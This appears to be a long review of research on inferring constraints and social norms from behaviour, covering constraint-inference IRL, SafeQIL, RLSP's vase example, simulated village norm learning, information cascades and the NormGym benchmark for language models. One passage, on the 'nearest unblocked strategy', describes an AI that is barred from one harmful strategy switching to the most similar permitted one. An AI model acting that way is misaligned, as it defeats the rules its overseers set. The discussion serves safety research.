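Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) study that case in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an agent on a small grid can earn 10 units by reaching a goal. The direct route passes through a forbidden cell, and the permitted route is two steps longer. Rewards lose 30% of their value with each step of delay.

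At the cell where the routes divide, the direct route has a value of 4.9 and the permitted one about 2.4, but the demonstrator takes the permitted route. A learner can explain this choice equally well with a prohibition on the forbidden cell or with a penalty of 3 there, which lowers the direct route's value to 1.9.

Yue and colleagues then double the reward at the goal to 20 and make some of the moves less reliable. With the penalty of 3, the direct route is now worth 6.8 and the permitted one about 4.0, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. An agent with a prohibition still takes the permitted route. The agent with the penalty would have entered the cell even if only the reward had changed, since the permitted route would then have been worth 4.8. The penalty no longer keeps the agent out once the reward exceeds about 12.

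The demonstration shows only that the penalty must be at least 2.5. A penalty of 100 would have fitted it just as well, and would have worked until the reward reached about 400. But IRL gives the learner no reason to choose a much larger penalty, and the usual preference for small weights favours the minimum.

Experiments on four 7-by-7 grids gave similar results. Yue and colleagues learned a penalty and a separate constraint in settings where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, then tested them in settings where it earned between 2 and 15 and movement was less predictable. The penalty was faster to learn, but it led the agent into forbidden cells in the new settings. With the separate constraint, violations fell to zero and the reward approached the expert's. The constraint also did better in a test with the half-cheetah.

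The constraint takes more data to learn. In the theoretical guarantees, the number of samples it needs grows faster by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The guarantees give upper limits, so the difference in practice may be smaller.

The extra samples go towards estimating how much each untaken action would have earned. Yue and colleagues show that a cost function explains an optimal demonstrator's behaviour only if it treats three kinds of action differently:

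- an action the demonstrator takes adds no cost beyond the average for the demonstrator's behaviour in that state
- an untaken action that would have earned more does add cost, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it
- an untaken action that would have earned no more does not add cost

The third condition prevents the learner from forbidding everything that nobody did. It also means the safety guarantee transfers only for rule-breaking actions that would be advantageous in both the old setting and the new one. If a forbidden action offered no advantage during the demonstrations but does later, the learner may have no constraint against it.

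For soft constraints, the separate cost function has a smaller advantage. In one grid test, the penalty remained safe when the goal reward rose from 1 to 1.4 but failed at 1.6 and above, while the cost function remained safe up to 2, the highest value tested. The cost function can fail, however, when movement changes. Suppose entering a cell has a true cost of 1, the learner estimates 0.85, and the limit is 0.8. A path that always enters the cell exceeds the limit under either value. If the same path enters the cell only 90% of the time in the new setting, its true expected cost is 0.9, still above the limit, but the learner's estimate falls to 0.765, so it allows the path.

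Yue and colleagues carry the learned penalty over as a penalty, so their results don't contradict the proposal by Hugessen and colleagues. If the learner instead used the function that assigns a cost of 3 to the forbidden cell and required the total cost to be zero, the agent would stay out of that cell however large the reward. Small errors would also be more serious, because a cost of 0.01 on a harmless cell would keep the agent out of that cell too.

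Requiring a total of zero also assumes that the rule is a prohibition rather than a large cost. In the hard-constraint experiments, the true rule was a prohibition, and the learner with the separate constraint was given this in advance. If the demonstrators had only been avoiding a cost, the penalty might have correctly predicted that they would take the direct route for a larger reward, and the constraint would have been too strict. The demonstrations on the original grid are the same in both cases. Distinguishing them requires demonstrations with higher rewards, or other information about what kind of rule it is.

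### Avoiding unfamiliar states

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) avoid choosing between a prohibition and a large cost in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* by not inferring a rule. They argue that multiplying the scores of every step in a trajectory is too strict. For example, 1,000 steps that each score 0.999 have a product of only 0.37. They also point out that an agent may accept a state of doubtful safety if the reward is high enough.

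Their algorithm, SafeQIL, estimates the probability *p* that a state resembles those in the demonstrations. In effect, the agent's reward for a step is

*p* × (task reward) + (1 − *p*) × log *p*

If the task reward is 1, a state with *p* = 0.9 gives 0.89, one with *p* = 0.5 gives 0.15, and one with *p* = 0.1 gives −1.97. The algorithm also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than the most similar state in the demonstrations. Because it scores each step separately, an agent that has strayed from familiar states can still gain by returning to them.

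Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks with hazards. People controlled the robots by keyboard to provide 40 demonstrations per task, none of which broke a safety rule. The table shows the average reward, then the average safety cost (lower is better).

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | Imitation only | No safety training | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
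| Circle within boundaries | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Drive to buttons | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL always had a lower safety cost than the agent with no safety training, by 30% to 93%. It was also safer on every task than the method of Anwar and colleagues, which was tested with two groups of settings. VICRL was safer than SafeQIL on three tasks, but it earned much less reward on two of them. SafeQIL also did poorly on those two tasks, where its reward was negative. None of the learners performed nearly as well as the people, who earned positive rewards on every task without any violations.

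The evidence for the limit on the value of unfamiliar states is weak. When the researchers removed the limit on the first task, the average safety cost fell from 34 to 29, although results varied more between the three runs.

SafeQIL treats unfamiliar states as risky, even if the demonstrators had no reason to visit them. A driving policy trained this way on motorway recordings would treat tailgating as risky, but it would also treat driving on an empty country lane as risky.

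## An unbroken vase: inferring avoidance without watching anyone

The methods so far all learn from records of what people did or chose. A household robot often has no such records, because it arrives after people have been living in a place for years, but it can still observe the state they have left the place in. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot whose owner, Alice, asks it to go to a purple door. A fragile vase stands on the shortest route, and Alice forgets to mention it. The vase is intact although Alice has been using the room for some time, so the robot can infer that she took care not to break it.

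Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, infer by elimination that Alice probably wants the vase intact. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it, and if she had been indifferent, she would probably have knocked it over at some point.

### Vases and dust

The strength of this argument depends on how long Alice has been there. Suppose someone who wants the vase broken has a 50% chance of breaking it on any given day, someone who is indifferent has a 5% chance, and someone who takes care has a 0.1% chance. The robot initially considers these three attitudes equally likely.

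| Time Alice has been in the room | Chance the vase is intact if she wants it broken | If she is indifferent | If she takes care | Posterior that she takes care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 95% | 99.9% | 41% |
| 1 week | 0.8% | 70% | 99% | 58% |
| 30 days | practically zero | 21% | 97% | 82% |
| 90 days | practically zero | 1% | 91% | 99% |

Each day the vase survives multiplies the odds that people care about it, rather than being indifferent to it, by only 1.05, but 90 days multiply them by about 92. The robot can get all 90 days of evidence from one look at the intact vase, because a broken vase would have stayed broken.

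As at the bridge, the result also depends on how likely the untaken action was, here 5%. If the vase stood in a corner where even an indifferent person had only a 0.1% chance of breaking it each day, we could not tell care from indifference by its survival, no matter how many years passed.

Dust on the vase is much weaker evidence. As Shah and Krasheninnikov explain, a vase gets dusty without any effort from Alice, so it would be dusty under most of the preferences she might have. Suppose someone who likes dust never wipes the vase, and someone who is indifferent to dust has a 2% chance of having wiped it recently. Finding dust then multiplies the odds that Alice likes dust rather than is indifferent to it by 1/0.98, or about 1.02. More time doesn't help, because dust shows only that nobody has wiped the vase lately. Dust is some evidence that Alice doesn't care much about clean vases, since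 she could have wiped it off. A spotless vase would be better evidence that she does care, because someone must have cleaned it.

A robot looking at a room afterwards also can't tell whether someone avoided an action that would have left no trace. In Shah and colleagues' example, the room looks the same whether or not Alice has walked on the carpet, so the robot can't learn from it how she feels about carpets. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a carpet that does show wear. If that carpet is unworn even though people could have crossed it instead of taking a paved path to the same place, a robot can infer that they avoided it on purpose.

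Sometimes the evidence is the effort someone put into making a thing. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, point out that anyone who walks into a room and finds an elaborate house of cards will immediately be careful around it. Even if they have never seen one before, they can tell that someone worked hard on it and so must have cared about it.

### Summing over possible pasts

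Shah and colleagues turn this reasoning into a form of IRL with a single observation, the present state s₀. They assume that Alice is noisily rational and has been acting for T steps, starting from an earlier state s₋T. The list θ holds the weights that her reward gives to features such as the number of broken vases. The probability of the present state is

p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of p(past | θ) over all pasts that end in s₀

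The probability of one past is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability of Alice's action and the probability of that action's result. In the vase example, the chance that the vase is intact under each attitude is the sum of these probabilities over all the pasts that end with it intact.

The learner looks for the weights that make s₀ most probable. When actions have certain outcomes, it uses the subtraction from maximum-entropy IRL, with possible pasts in place of demonstrations, and changes the weights in proportion to

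(average features over pasts that end in s₀) − (average features expected from the same starting points)

The first average weights each past by its probability given s₀ and the current θ. If the learner currently assumes that Alice is indifferent to broken vases, many of the futures it simulates from the starting point contain one, but none of the pasts that end with the vase intact do. The difference is negative, so the reward for broken vases falls. When outcomes are uncertain, the full formula also corrects for chance events in each past.

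Listing every past is impossible even for small problems. With five actions and 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion sequences of actions. The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), uses dynamic programming instead:

1. Working backwards from the present, compute how a person with reward θ would act in each state at each step, and what features would follow.
2. Working forwards from the possible starting states, compute the probability of reaching each state at each step. Carry along a running total of the gradient for all the pasts that lead there.
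3. Take the total for s₀, divide it by the probability of s₀, and adjust θ. Repeat until the weights settle.

Shah and colleagues add the usual preference for small weights. They also tried sampling from the whole posterior, but this was slower and noisier.

### Tests in five small worlds

The inferred reward is usually highest in the present state, so a robot that maximised it would often do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore gave the robot a task reward that left something out, and added the inferred reward to it:

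θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_task

They tuned λ, which sets the balance between the two, and did the same for the methods they compared with RLSP. One of these methods used only the task reward. Another penalised any change in the features of the present state. A third, relative reachability, penalised actions that made states unreachable if those states would have stayed reachable had the robot done nothing. In the table, "partly" means that the method worked only with a small penalty.

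| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Moving toy train | no | no | yes | yes |
| Apples to collect | no | no | no | yes |
| Batteries, complete task reward | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Batteries, incomplete task reward | no | no | no | yes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | no | yes | yes | no |

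The toy train shows why a robot should not try to keep everything as it is. The train moves along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with a penalty for change broke the train at once, because this stopped the train's position from changing. RLSP penalised a broken train but gave no weight to the train's position, because the position didn't help to explain the present state.

In the apple test, the basket was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples. RLSP inferred that she wants apples in the basket, and the robot collected more without instruction. In the battery test, one of the two batteries was gone and the train was still running. RLSP inferred that Alice wants the train running, so its robot used the remaining battery when the train needed it. The two penalty methods treated using the battery as unwanted damage. RLSP also wrongly inferred that Alice dislikes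 batteries, because getting rid of batteries and keeping the train running would lead to almost the same state.

RLSP failed when the vase was far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. It gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase on its way to a different door.

This failure disappeared when the learner didn't know where Alice had started and treated every state as equally likely. It then considered pasts in which she started at the purple door, where the quickest route would have broken the vase. The result is less reassuring than it looks, because Alice never had that opportunity. The robot reached the right conclusion from pasts that didn't happen, and would have reached it even if she had been indifferent to the vase. In the ordinary vase test, the uncertainty made the penalty smaller, because in many of the possible pasts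 she was never near the vase. It also removed a false liking for carpets that RLSP had inferred when it knew her starting point.

### What the robot has to know already

The learner must also assume a value for T, the length of time Alice has been acting. If T is too small, almost any preference fits, because one or two steps could serve many goals. When T was too large, RLSP still learned what to avoid but did worse at learning tasks. For example, someone who has collected only two apples in 100 steps can't want apples very much. In the battery test, the only explanation with T = 100 was that Alice had waited until step 98 to power the train, which fits no reward well.

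Shah and colleagues report that using the wrong T did no worse than ignoring the inferred reward. But in their vase tests Alice did want the vase intact, so overestimating T could only strengthen a correct conclusion. In the numerical example, a robot that assumed Alice had been there for 90 days, when she had been there for a week, would be 99% sure that she takes care, although the evidence supports only 58% confidence. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) describes RLSP as highly sensitive to T and avoids the problem by summing over pasts of every length.

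RLSP also treats the present state as the end of Alice's plans, so a robot that arrived the day before she moved house might infer that she prefers to keep her belongings in boxes.

Above all, the robot must know how the world works. If it didn't know that dust settles by itself, it would take a dusty vase as a sign that Alice wants it dusty. Without knowing how the world works, it could only look for patterns, such as all the vases being intact, and try to preserve them. But the same robot might notice that most cliffs have no warning signs and try to stop people from putting them up. Shah and colleagues also chose the features by hand. If the reward could be any function of the state, the learner could explain any state it observed by giving that state a reward of 1 and all others 0.

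*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxes some of these requirements. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, learns the features. It also trains one network to predict the last action from the present state and another to predict the state before that action. It alternates between the two to generate likely pasts instead of summing over all of them. From a single snapshot of a simulated half-cheetah balancing on its front leg, the algorithm learned a rough version of the balance, although the cheetah's head sometimes touched the ground. The snapshot included the speed of each joint, which made the task easier.

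Deep RLSP still needs a simulator, and Lindner and Shah leave safety constraints such as "don't break the vase" to future work. So the direct evidence that a learner can infer avoidance from the state of a room comes from small gridworlds.

Even a perfect model of the world would not reveal every preference. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess doesn't show how tidy he would like the room to be. Shah and colleagues note that RLSP would not infer that people want the air to contain oxygen, because the air contains oxygen in spite of what people do. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), which uses the arrangement of a room to decide where new objects belong, points out that people often accept several places for the same thing. A cup on one shelf is therefore only weak evidence against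 putting cups on another.

### Is it enough to learn what not to do?

Rohin Shah, one of the creators of RLSP, made a broader case in 2019 for teaching AI systems to follow human norms. He divides learning values into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He argues that ordinary AI research will keep making progress on what to do, and that catastrophe happens when a system hasn't learned what not to do. A system that avoided catastrophic actions would leave people in charge, who could use it to make better decisions and work out their values over time.

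Shah also thinks that norms are easier to learn than the full set of human values. People can't define their values, but they learn norms well, and even children learn not to litter or take other people's things. Researchers can check whether a system follows familiar norms, but they have no agreed list of human values to check against. People already rely on norms when they give instructions, since no contract with a cleaner lists everything the cleaner shouldn't break. Shah thinks following norms is plausibly enough to avoid catastrophe, but he doesn't claim that it is easier than other approaches to safety. He also doesn't propose that a powerful system should maximise the reward that RLSP infers.

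AI systems have had more trouble with unstated rules than this argument might suggest. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 language models as agents in 205 simulated scenarios. The requests looked simple, but a correct solution had to respect requirements that the user hadn't mentioned and that the agent could discover by exploring. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios. The scenarios also covered matters such as privacy and accessibility, and a model could fail either because it didn't explore or because it didn't understand what it found.

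A more basic objection applies even to a system that has learned its rules correctly. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes how an AI barred from one strategy will often choose the most similar one still allowed, which may be just as dangerous. Designers usually ban a strategy because the system was using it, and the system was using it because it earned a high reward. Suppose a robot earns 10 units by knocking the vase over on its way to the door, 9.9 by shoving aside the table the vase stands on, and 8 by walking around. A rule against touching the vase removes the first option, leaving the second as the most rewarding.

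Rules inferred from human behaviour are especially prone to this problem. If the table is too heavy for a person to move, the fact that nobody has moved it doesn't show whether anyone would mind if it were moved. A more capable system has more options that people never had the chance to decline. It can also do permitted things far more effectively than people can. A norm that lets people say whatever others find interesting is harmless among ordinary speakers, but it might cause harm if a machine could make its words almost impossible to ignore.

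Shah raised this objection himself. When asked how much it worried him, he said it was too early to know. He thought a system would very likely find a way around norms that were fixed in advance, but that the approach might work if the norms kept changing as fast as the world does.

A robot can learn about such changes only slowly from the state of a room. In the numerical example, the vase had to survive for a month before the probability that Alice takes care reached 82%, and a norm adopted last week would have left even less evidence. People often settle new norms by talking about them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, argues in the talk *Alignment is social* that AI should be aligned not only with individuals but also with the institutions through which groups settle what is acceptable. One such institution, in her view, is an office conversation about whether a coworker should have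 left the milk out. A robot that heard that conversation could learn the rule the same day, but might need weeks to infer it from looking in the fridge.

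## A simulated village: inferring shared norms from a whole group

Someone who joins a new workplace or moves to a new town can watch a whole group of people who mostly follow the same rules. Computer scientists call working out those rules norm identification. They usually study it in multi-agent systems, which are simulated societies of programs that each pursue their own goals.

### Rules from punishments and from plans

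Some early methods inferred norms from punishment. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2013) simulates a park in which an observer looks for sanctions, such as one visitor yelling at another, and uses data mining to find what tends to happen before them. If yelling usually follows littering, the observer concludes that the park has a norm against littering. The observer can't learn this norm if everyone uses the bins, because there are no sanctions for littering to observe.

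*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi 2020, first presented in 2013) deals with that case. The observer works out someone's goal and lists every plan that would reach it. Anything that occurs in the alternative plans but never in the plans people carry out is a possible prohibition. In an adapted version of the paper's example, many people fly from Aberdeen to Paris and none of them changes planes in London, so the observer suspects a rule against passing through London. It would suspect the same rule if London were just the most expensive connection, because the method ignores what plans cost. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost lead the method to infer prohibitions that don't exist.

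In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) combined both kinds of evidence. They wrote the candidate norms in temporal logic and used sanctions and ordinary journeys to update the odds that each norm was in force, compared with there being no norms at all. In their experiments, however, every plan for reaching a goal was equally likely. If a norm ruled out one plan in four, each use of a permitted plan multiplied the norm's odds by about 4/3, however good the avoided plan was.

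Their simulated agent watched journeys through a network of 35 places and then followed the 18 highest-ranked norms. After it had watched 20 journeys with almost no violations, about 65% of the journeys it chose were permitted, and its learned norms allowed 96% of all permitted journeys. By then, Oren and Meneguzzi's method had forbidden so much that it allowed none of the permitted journeys.

### Apples and a dirty river

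*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) added an estimate of what each action is worth. In its simulated village, agents gain reward by eating apples. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and more slowly as the nearby river gets dirtier. Any agent can clean the river, but cleaning earns no direct reward. Each agent has a marked plot and the appearance of a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". Nothing physically stops an agent from taking apples from a neighbour's plot.

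A Markov game is an MDP with several agents, each with its own reward. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's version, the norm-augmented Markov game, also gives each agent beliefs about which norms the whole group follows nearly all the time, and a cost for breaking them. An agent then tries to maximise

(own reward) − the sum, over the norms its action breaks, of P(norm) × cost(norm)

where P(norm) is the agent's current probability that the norm is in force.

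A prohibition is a pair ⟨Prohib, Post⟩, where Prohib picks out a set of actions and Post is a condition on the state that follows. An agent breaks the prohibition if it takes one of those actions and the condition then holds. In the rule against taking other people's apples, Prohib is "move to cell *c*", and Post is "*c* holds an apple and is on someone else's land". An obligation has a trigger, a condition to bring about and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

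The newcomer starts with a list of 68 candidate norms (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations) and gives each a probability of 5%. It assumes that the others share one set of norms, know them with certainty, and otherwise pursue their own interests. So when a villager gives up something valuable, a shared norm is a likely explanation.

To work out how likely a villager's action is under each candidate norm, the newcomer plans from the villager's point of view, computing Q, the long-run value of each action, including any penalty for breaking that norm. It assumes that the villager chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), which is the noisily rational model with β = 1.

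An exact calculation would have to compare every possible set of norms, and 68 candidate norms can form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan instead use a mean-field approximation, which updates each norm separately as though it were the only one that might be in force.

### One apple left on the tree

Suppose a villager stands next to an apple on a neighbour's land and can step either to the apple or to an empty cell. In the paper's settings, an apple is worth 1, an action subtracts 0.01 and breaking a prohibition subtracts 1. For simplicity, assume the villager's prospects afterwards are the same either way.

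| | Value of taking the apple | Value of passing it | Probability of passing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.99 | −0.01 | 27% |
| Rule against taking others' apples | −0.01 | −0.01 | 50% |

The villager passes the apple without taking it. This behavior is 0.50 / 0.27 = 1.86 times as probable with the rule as without it, so the odds rise from 1 to 19 to 1.86 to 19, and the probability from 5% to 8.9%. After ten such passes the probability reaches 96%, and the newcomer, which obeys any norm it considers at least 95% probable, starts to leave other people's apples alone. If it then sees someone take one, the odds fall by about a third and the probability drops to 94.7%, just below the threshold. In Scobee and Sastry's method, a single violation would have eliminated the rule.

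The evidence from one pass is weaker than it was at the bridge because here a norm is a cost, which a villager may decide to pay. If taking the apple is worth Δ more than passing it, before any penalty, a pass multiplies the odds by

(1 + e^Δ) / (1 + e^(Δ − 1))

This can never exceed *e*, about 2.7, no matter how tempting the apple is. As in the bridge example, it also always stays above 1, so many passes can lead the newcomer to infer a false rule even if the villager had something better to do. With Δ = −2, it takes 76 passes to cross the 95% threshold, and three villagers acting for 300 steps give the newcomer 900 actions to learn from.

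### What the newcomer learned

In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced villagers for 300 steps. The villagers followed two prohibitions on taking apples and three obligations, including the cleaner's duty to clean the river and the farmer's duty to give the cleaner apples in return. The newcomer learned most of these norms in that time. According to Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, methods that learn norms by trial and error need millions of steps. But those methods lack the newcomer's list of candidate norms and model of the village, so the comparison mostly shows how much that knowledge helps.

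The table shows recall and precision, averaged over 13 runs. Recall is the share of real norms that the newcomer accepted, and precision is the share of accepted norms that were real.

| Steps watched | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

These figures correspond to roughly one real norm and one or two false ones after 75 steps, and about four real norms and nine false ones after 300 steps. Watching for longer therefore added more false norms than real ones. When the villagers followed only one norm, final precision was 0.06, which also corresponds to about nine false norms.

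When the villagers followed the five norms, they collected more reward in total, and fewer apple fields dried up. Cleaning the river made the largest difference. The rule against picking apples where few were left had little effect, perhaps because it also kept the villagers from collecting some apples.

### Two sources of false rules

The newcomer inferred some false rules from states that the villagers avoided by accident. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call these rules "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the newcomer inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The village had no such rule, but the cleaner kept the river from getting that dirty. One possible reason is that the planned values depend on what happens several steps ahead, so a villager who keeps cleaning may seem to be avoiding a state in which it would have to stand still.

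A false rule about a state does no harm until that state occurs. Oren and Meneguzzi made a similar point about places that people can reach only by breaking another rule. A learner will wrongly mark these places as forbidden, but anyone who obeys the real rules will never go there. The river, however, could become 60% dirty if the cleaner fell ill, and a newcomer that obeyed the false rule would then stand still when someone needed to go and clean it.

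The other false rules came from scoring overlapping norms separately. Suppose the villagers leave ten apples untaken, all of them on other people's land and with few apples around them. The newcomer considers one rule against taking apples from other people's land and another against taking apples from sparse patches. Each rule explains why the villagers left all ten, so each reaches 96%.

But if one rule is in force, it already explains the passes, so the other isn't needed. Statisticians call this explaining away. Suppose the penalty for breaking both rules at once is no greater than for breaking one. A learner that compared all four combinations would be 98% sure that at least one rule was in force, but would give each only about a 50% chance. To tell the rules apart, it would need to see what villagers do with a neighbour's apple in a dense patch, or with one of their own in a sparse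 patch.

Some overlaps are minor mistakes. A newcomer that correctly learns not to take other people's apples may also accept a rule against taking them when fewer than four others are nearby. The second rule lowers the newcomer's precision, but obeying it changes nothing because the first rule already forbids the same acts. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's figure of 0.32 therefore doesn't show how often the newcomer would have avoided something harmless. Cranefield and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring precision and recall on behaviour instead of on the list of norms.

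### Passing norms on

The newcomer found obligations harder to learn when villagers often failed to fulfil them. After 300 steps, its average confidence in the farmer's duty to pay was only 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often didn't reach them in time, so the newcomer tended to conclude that the duty didn't exist. A person who saw the chase would probably have guessed that the farmer did have a duty to pay.

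In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave six villagers, two in each role, limited lifespans. Only three of these original villagers knew the norms. Whenever a villager died, a newcomer with the same role and no knowledge of the norms took its place. The prohibition on overpicking apples survived even when each villager lived for 50 steps, but the obligations did not reliably survive even with lifespans of 600 steps.

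Part of the reason is that everyone has to obey the prohibition, so a newcomer can learn it from all five of the others. But a new cleaner can learn what cleaners must do only from another cleaner.

The way villagers chose which norms to follow probably made this worse. Every ten steps, each villager drew a new set of norms at random according to its current beliefs. If the draw left out a prohibition, the villager might violate it for a few steps, but leaving out an obligation could make it abandon a half-finished job. A villager that is 70% sure of an obligation that takes 20 steps has to draw it at least twice in a row, which happens at most 49% of the time. Unfinished jobs then give the others less reason to believe in the obligation, and the whole village gradually forgets it.

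### Rules that nobody started with

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also simulated a village of three newcomers with no experienced villagers. Each newcomer began with at most a slight belief in any norm, but by the end of many runs all three were confident of the same ones. When one villager tried following a norm it thought might exist, the others saw it give something up and came to believe in the norm more strongly. They then followed the norm more often, which strengthened the first villager's belief.

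Few of the most common norms were useful. In about 8 of the 13 runs, the villagers came to believe that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, and in about 6, that nobody may move while facing east. One of the few norms that could have helped anyone was a duty for egalitarians to clean the river, which also emerged in about 8 runs.

By the end, the belief about facing east was correct in the sense that the villagers did expect one another to follow the rule. But none of them had known of such a rule at the start. Each took the others' hesitation as a sign that they knew the rule, because the method assumes that everyone else already knows the norms. That assumption held for the three experienced villagers in the main experiment, but not here.

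### When people copy one another

A learner that watches a whole group gets more observations and can discount personal quirks. One villager may dislike apples, but they probably don't all dislike them. As at the bridge, though, watching more people helps much less if their choices aren't independent, for example because they copy one another.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes how quickly this can happen. Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, and each traveller has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Travellers can see what earlier ones did but don't know their hints. Ann goes first. Her hint suggests the bridge is closed, so she avoids it. Bob goes next. If his hint agrees with Ann's, he avoids the bridge too. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin.

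If both avoid the bridge, Carol knows that Ann's hint was "closed" and that Bob's probably was. Together these outweigh her own hint, so she stays away even if hers was "open". Her choice therefore gives later observers no new information, and they all stay away too. Economists call this an information cascade.

A learner that saw ten travellers avoid the bridge and treated their choices as independent would calculate odds of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, that it was closed. But only Ann's and Bob's choices are informative, so the correct odds are about 3 to 1, however many more travellers avoid the bridge.

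Real abstentions can spread in the same way without any rule. In the United States, a kidney available for transplant is offered to waiting patients one after another. *The Sound of Silence* (Zhang, 2010) found that patients took earlier refusals as a sign that the kidney was poor and became more likely to refuse it themselves, so usable kidneys went to waste during a shortage. A learner that saw only the refusals might infer a rule against accepting those kidneys.

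People also tend to make this mistake when they judge other people's opinions. *Majority rules*, a review of research on how people combine opinions, reports that participants consistently failed to account for how correlated their informants' views were.

Copying can even sustain a norm that most people dislike. Neill's *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations* models people who like to follow established norms and who infer others' preferences from their actions. Most of them can end up doing something they would rather not do because they mistakenly believe the majority prefers it. An experiment in *'Everybody's doing it'* (Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy, 2025) supports the view that bad norms persist because people are unsure what others want.

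A newcomer that only wants to fit in may still do well to follow such a norm. But it shouldn't conclude that the group values what the norm protects, or that each follower has a separate reason for following it. Better evidence would come from people who had no chance to copy each other, such as villagers who grew up apart and still leave their neighbours' apples alone.

### Language models as newcomers

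Sanctions are another source of evidence. None of the village experiments included them, although the list of candidate norms had one rule about punishing violators. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest adding them, since a sanction both shows that a norm exists and gives people a reason to obey it. One of the research questions in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a 2026 work on agents that follow norms, is how to detect prohibitions without enforcement.

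*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can use both sanctions and other people's behaviour to infer norms. A model controls a newcomer in a simulated place, such as a café or a clothes shop, where five to nine other agents follow a hidden norm. Anyone who breaks it gets a red cross that everybody can see. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take, so a model can't rely on norms it already knows. *NormAct* (2026), by contrast, tests whether AI planners follow unstated norms that they could recognise from the scene, such as traffic rules.

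After 200 steps in NormGym, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without breaking the norm. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate of the models tested, at 55.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. The human success rate was 88%, but that includes only the best person on each of 25 norms.

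The models learned most from sanctions on their own actions, less from sanctions on others, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that nobody could move within six cells of a member of another group. It then saw other agents make 173 such moves without being sanctioned, but kept the rule until it was sanctioned for a move of its own. In the village method, each of those 173 moves would have lowered the probability of the supposed rule. Most of the human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

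Li and colleagues also trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions were permitted. On norms it had not seen in training, its success rate rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still hardly changed its beliefs after watching other agents.

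## A shop and a caregiving robot: other reasons for not acting

People sometimes hold back because they fear punishment, don't know what they are missing, or are working towards something else. The newcomer in the village assumed instead that anyone who gave up something valuable was following a shared norm. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe a simulated shop in which self-interest alone can explain what a shopper does.

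A trinket on the shelf costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the shopper, who can pick it up, put it down, pay for it or leave. A shopper who leaves with an unpaid trinket has stolen it, and with probability *p* is caught and loses 100. Even a thief who is caught keeps the trinket's value. Apart from a tiny cost for each moment spent in the shop, the options are therefore worth:

- buying: 60 − 30 = 30
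- stealing: 60 − 100*p*
- leaving with nothing: 0

A purely self-interested shopper steals when *p* is below 0.3 and buys when it is above. If the price rose to 70, buying would be worth −10, so the shopper would steal when *p* was below 0.6 and otherwise go without.

### Learning from thieves

Suppose *p* is 0.1, so that stealing is worth 50. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent soon learns to steal, and Arnold and colleagues say that an IRL learner that watches it will surely learn to shoplift too. The learner would infer that the agent is rewarded for getting trinkets and keeping its money, and that it receives no penalty for theft. This is correct about the agent, but it is a mistake to use it as a guide to good behaviour.

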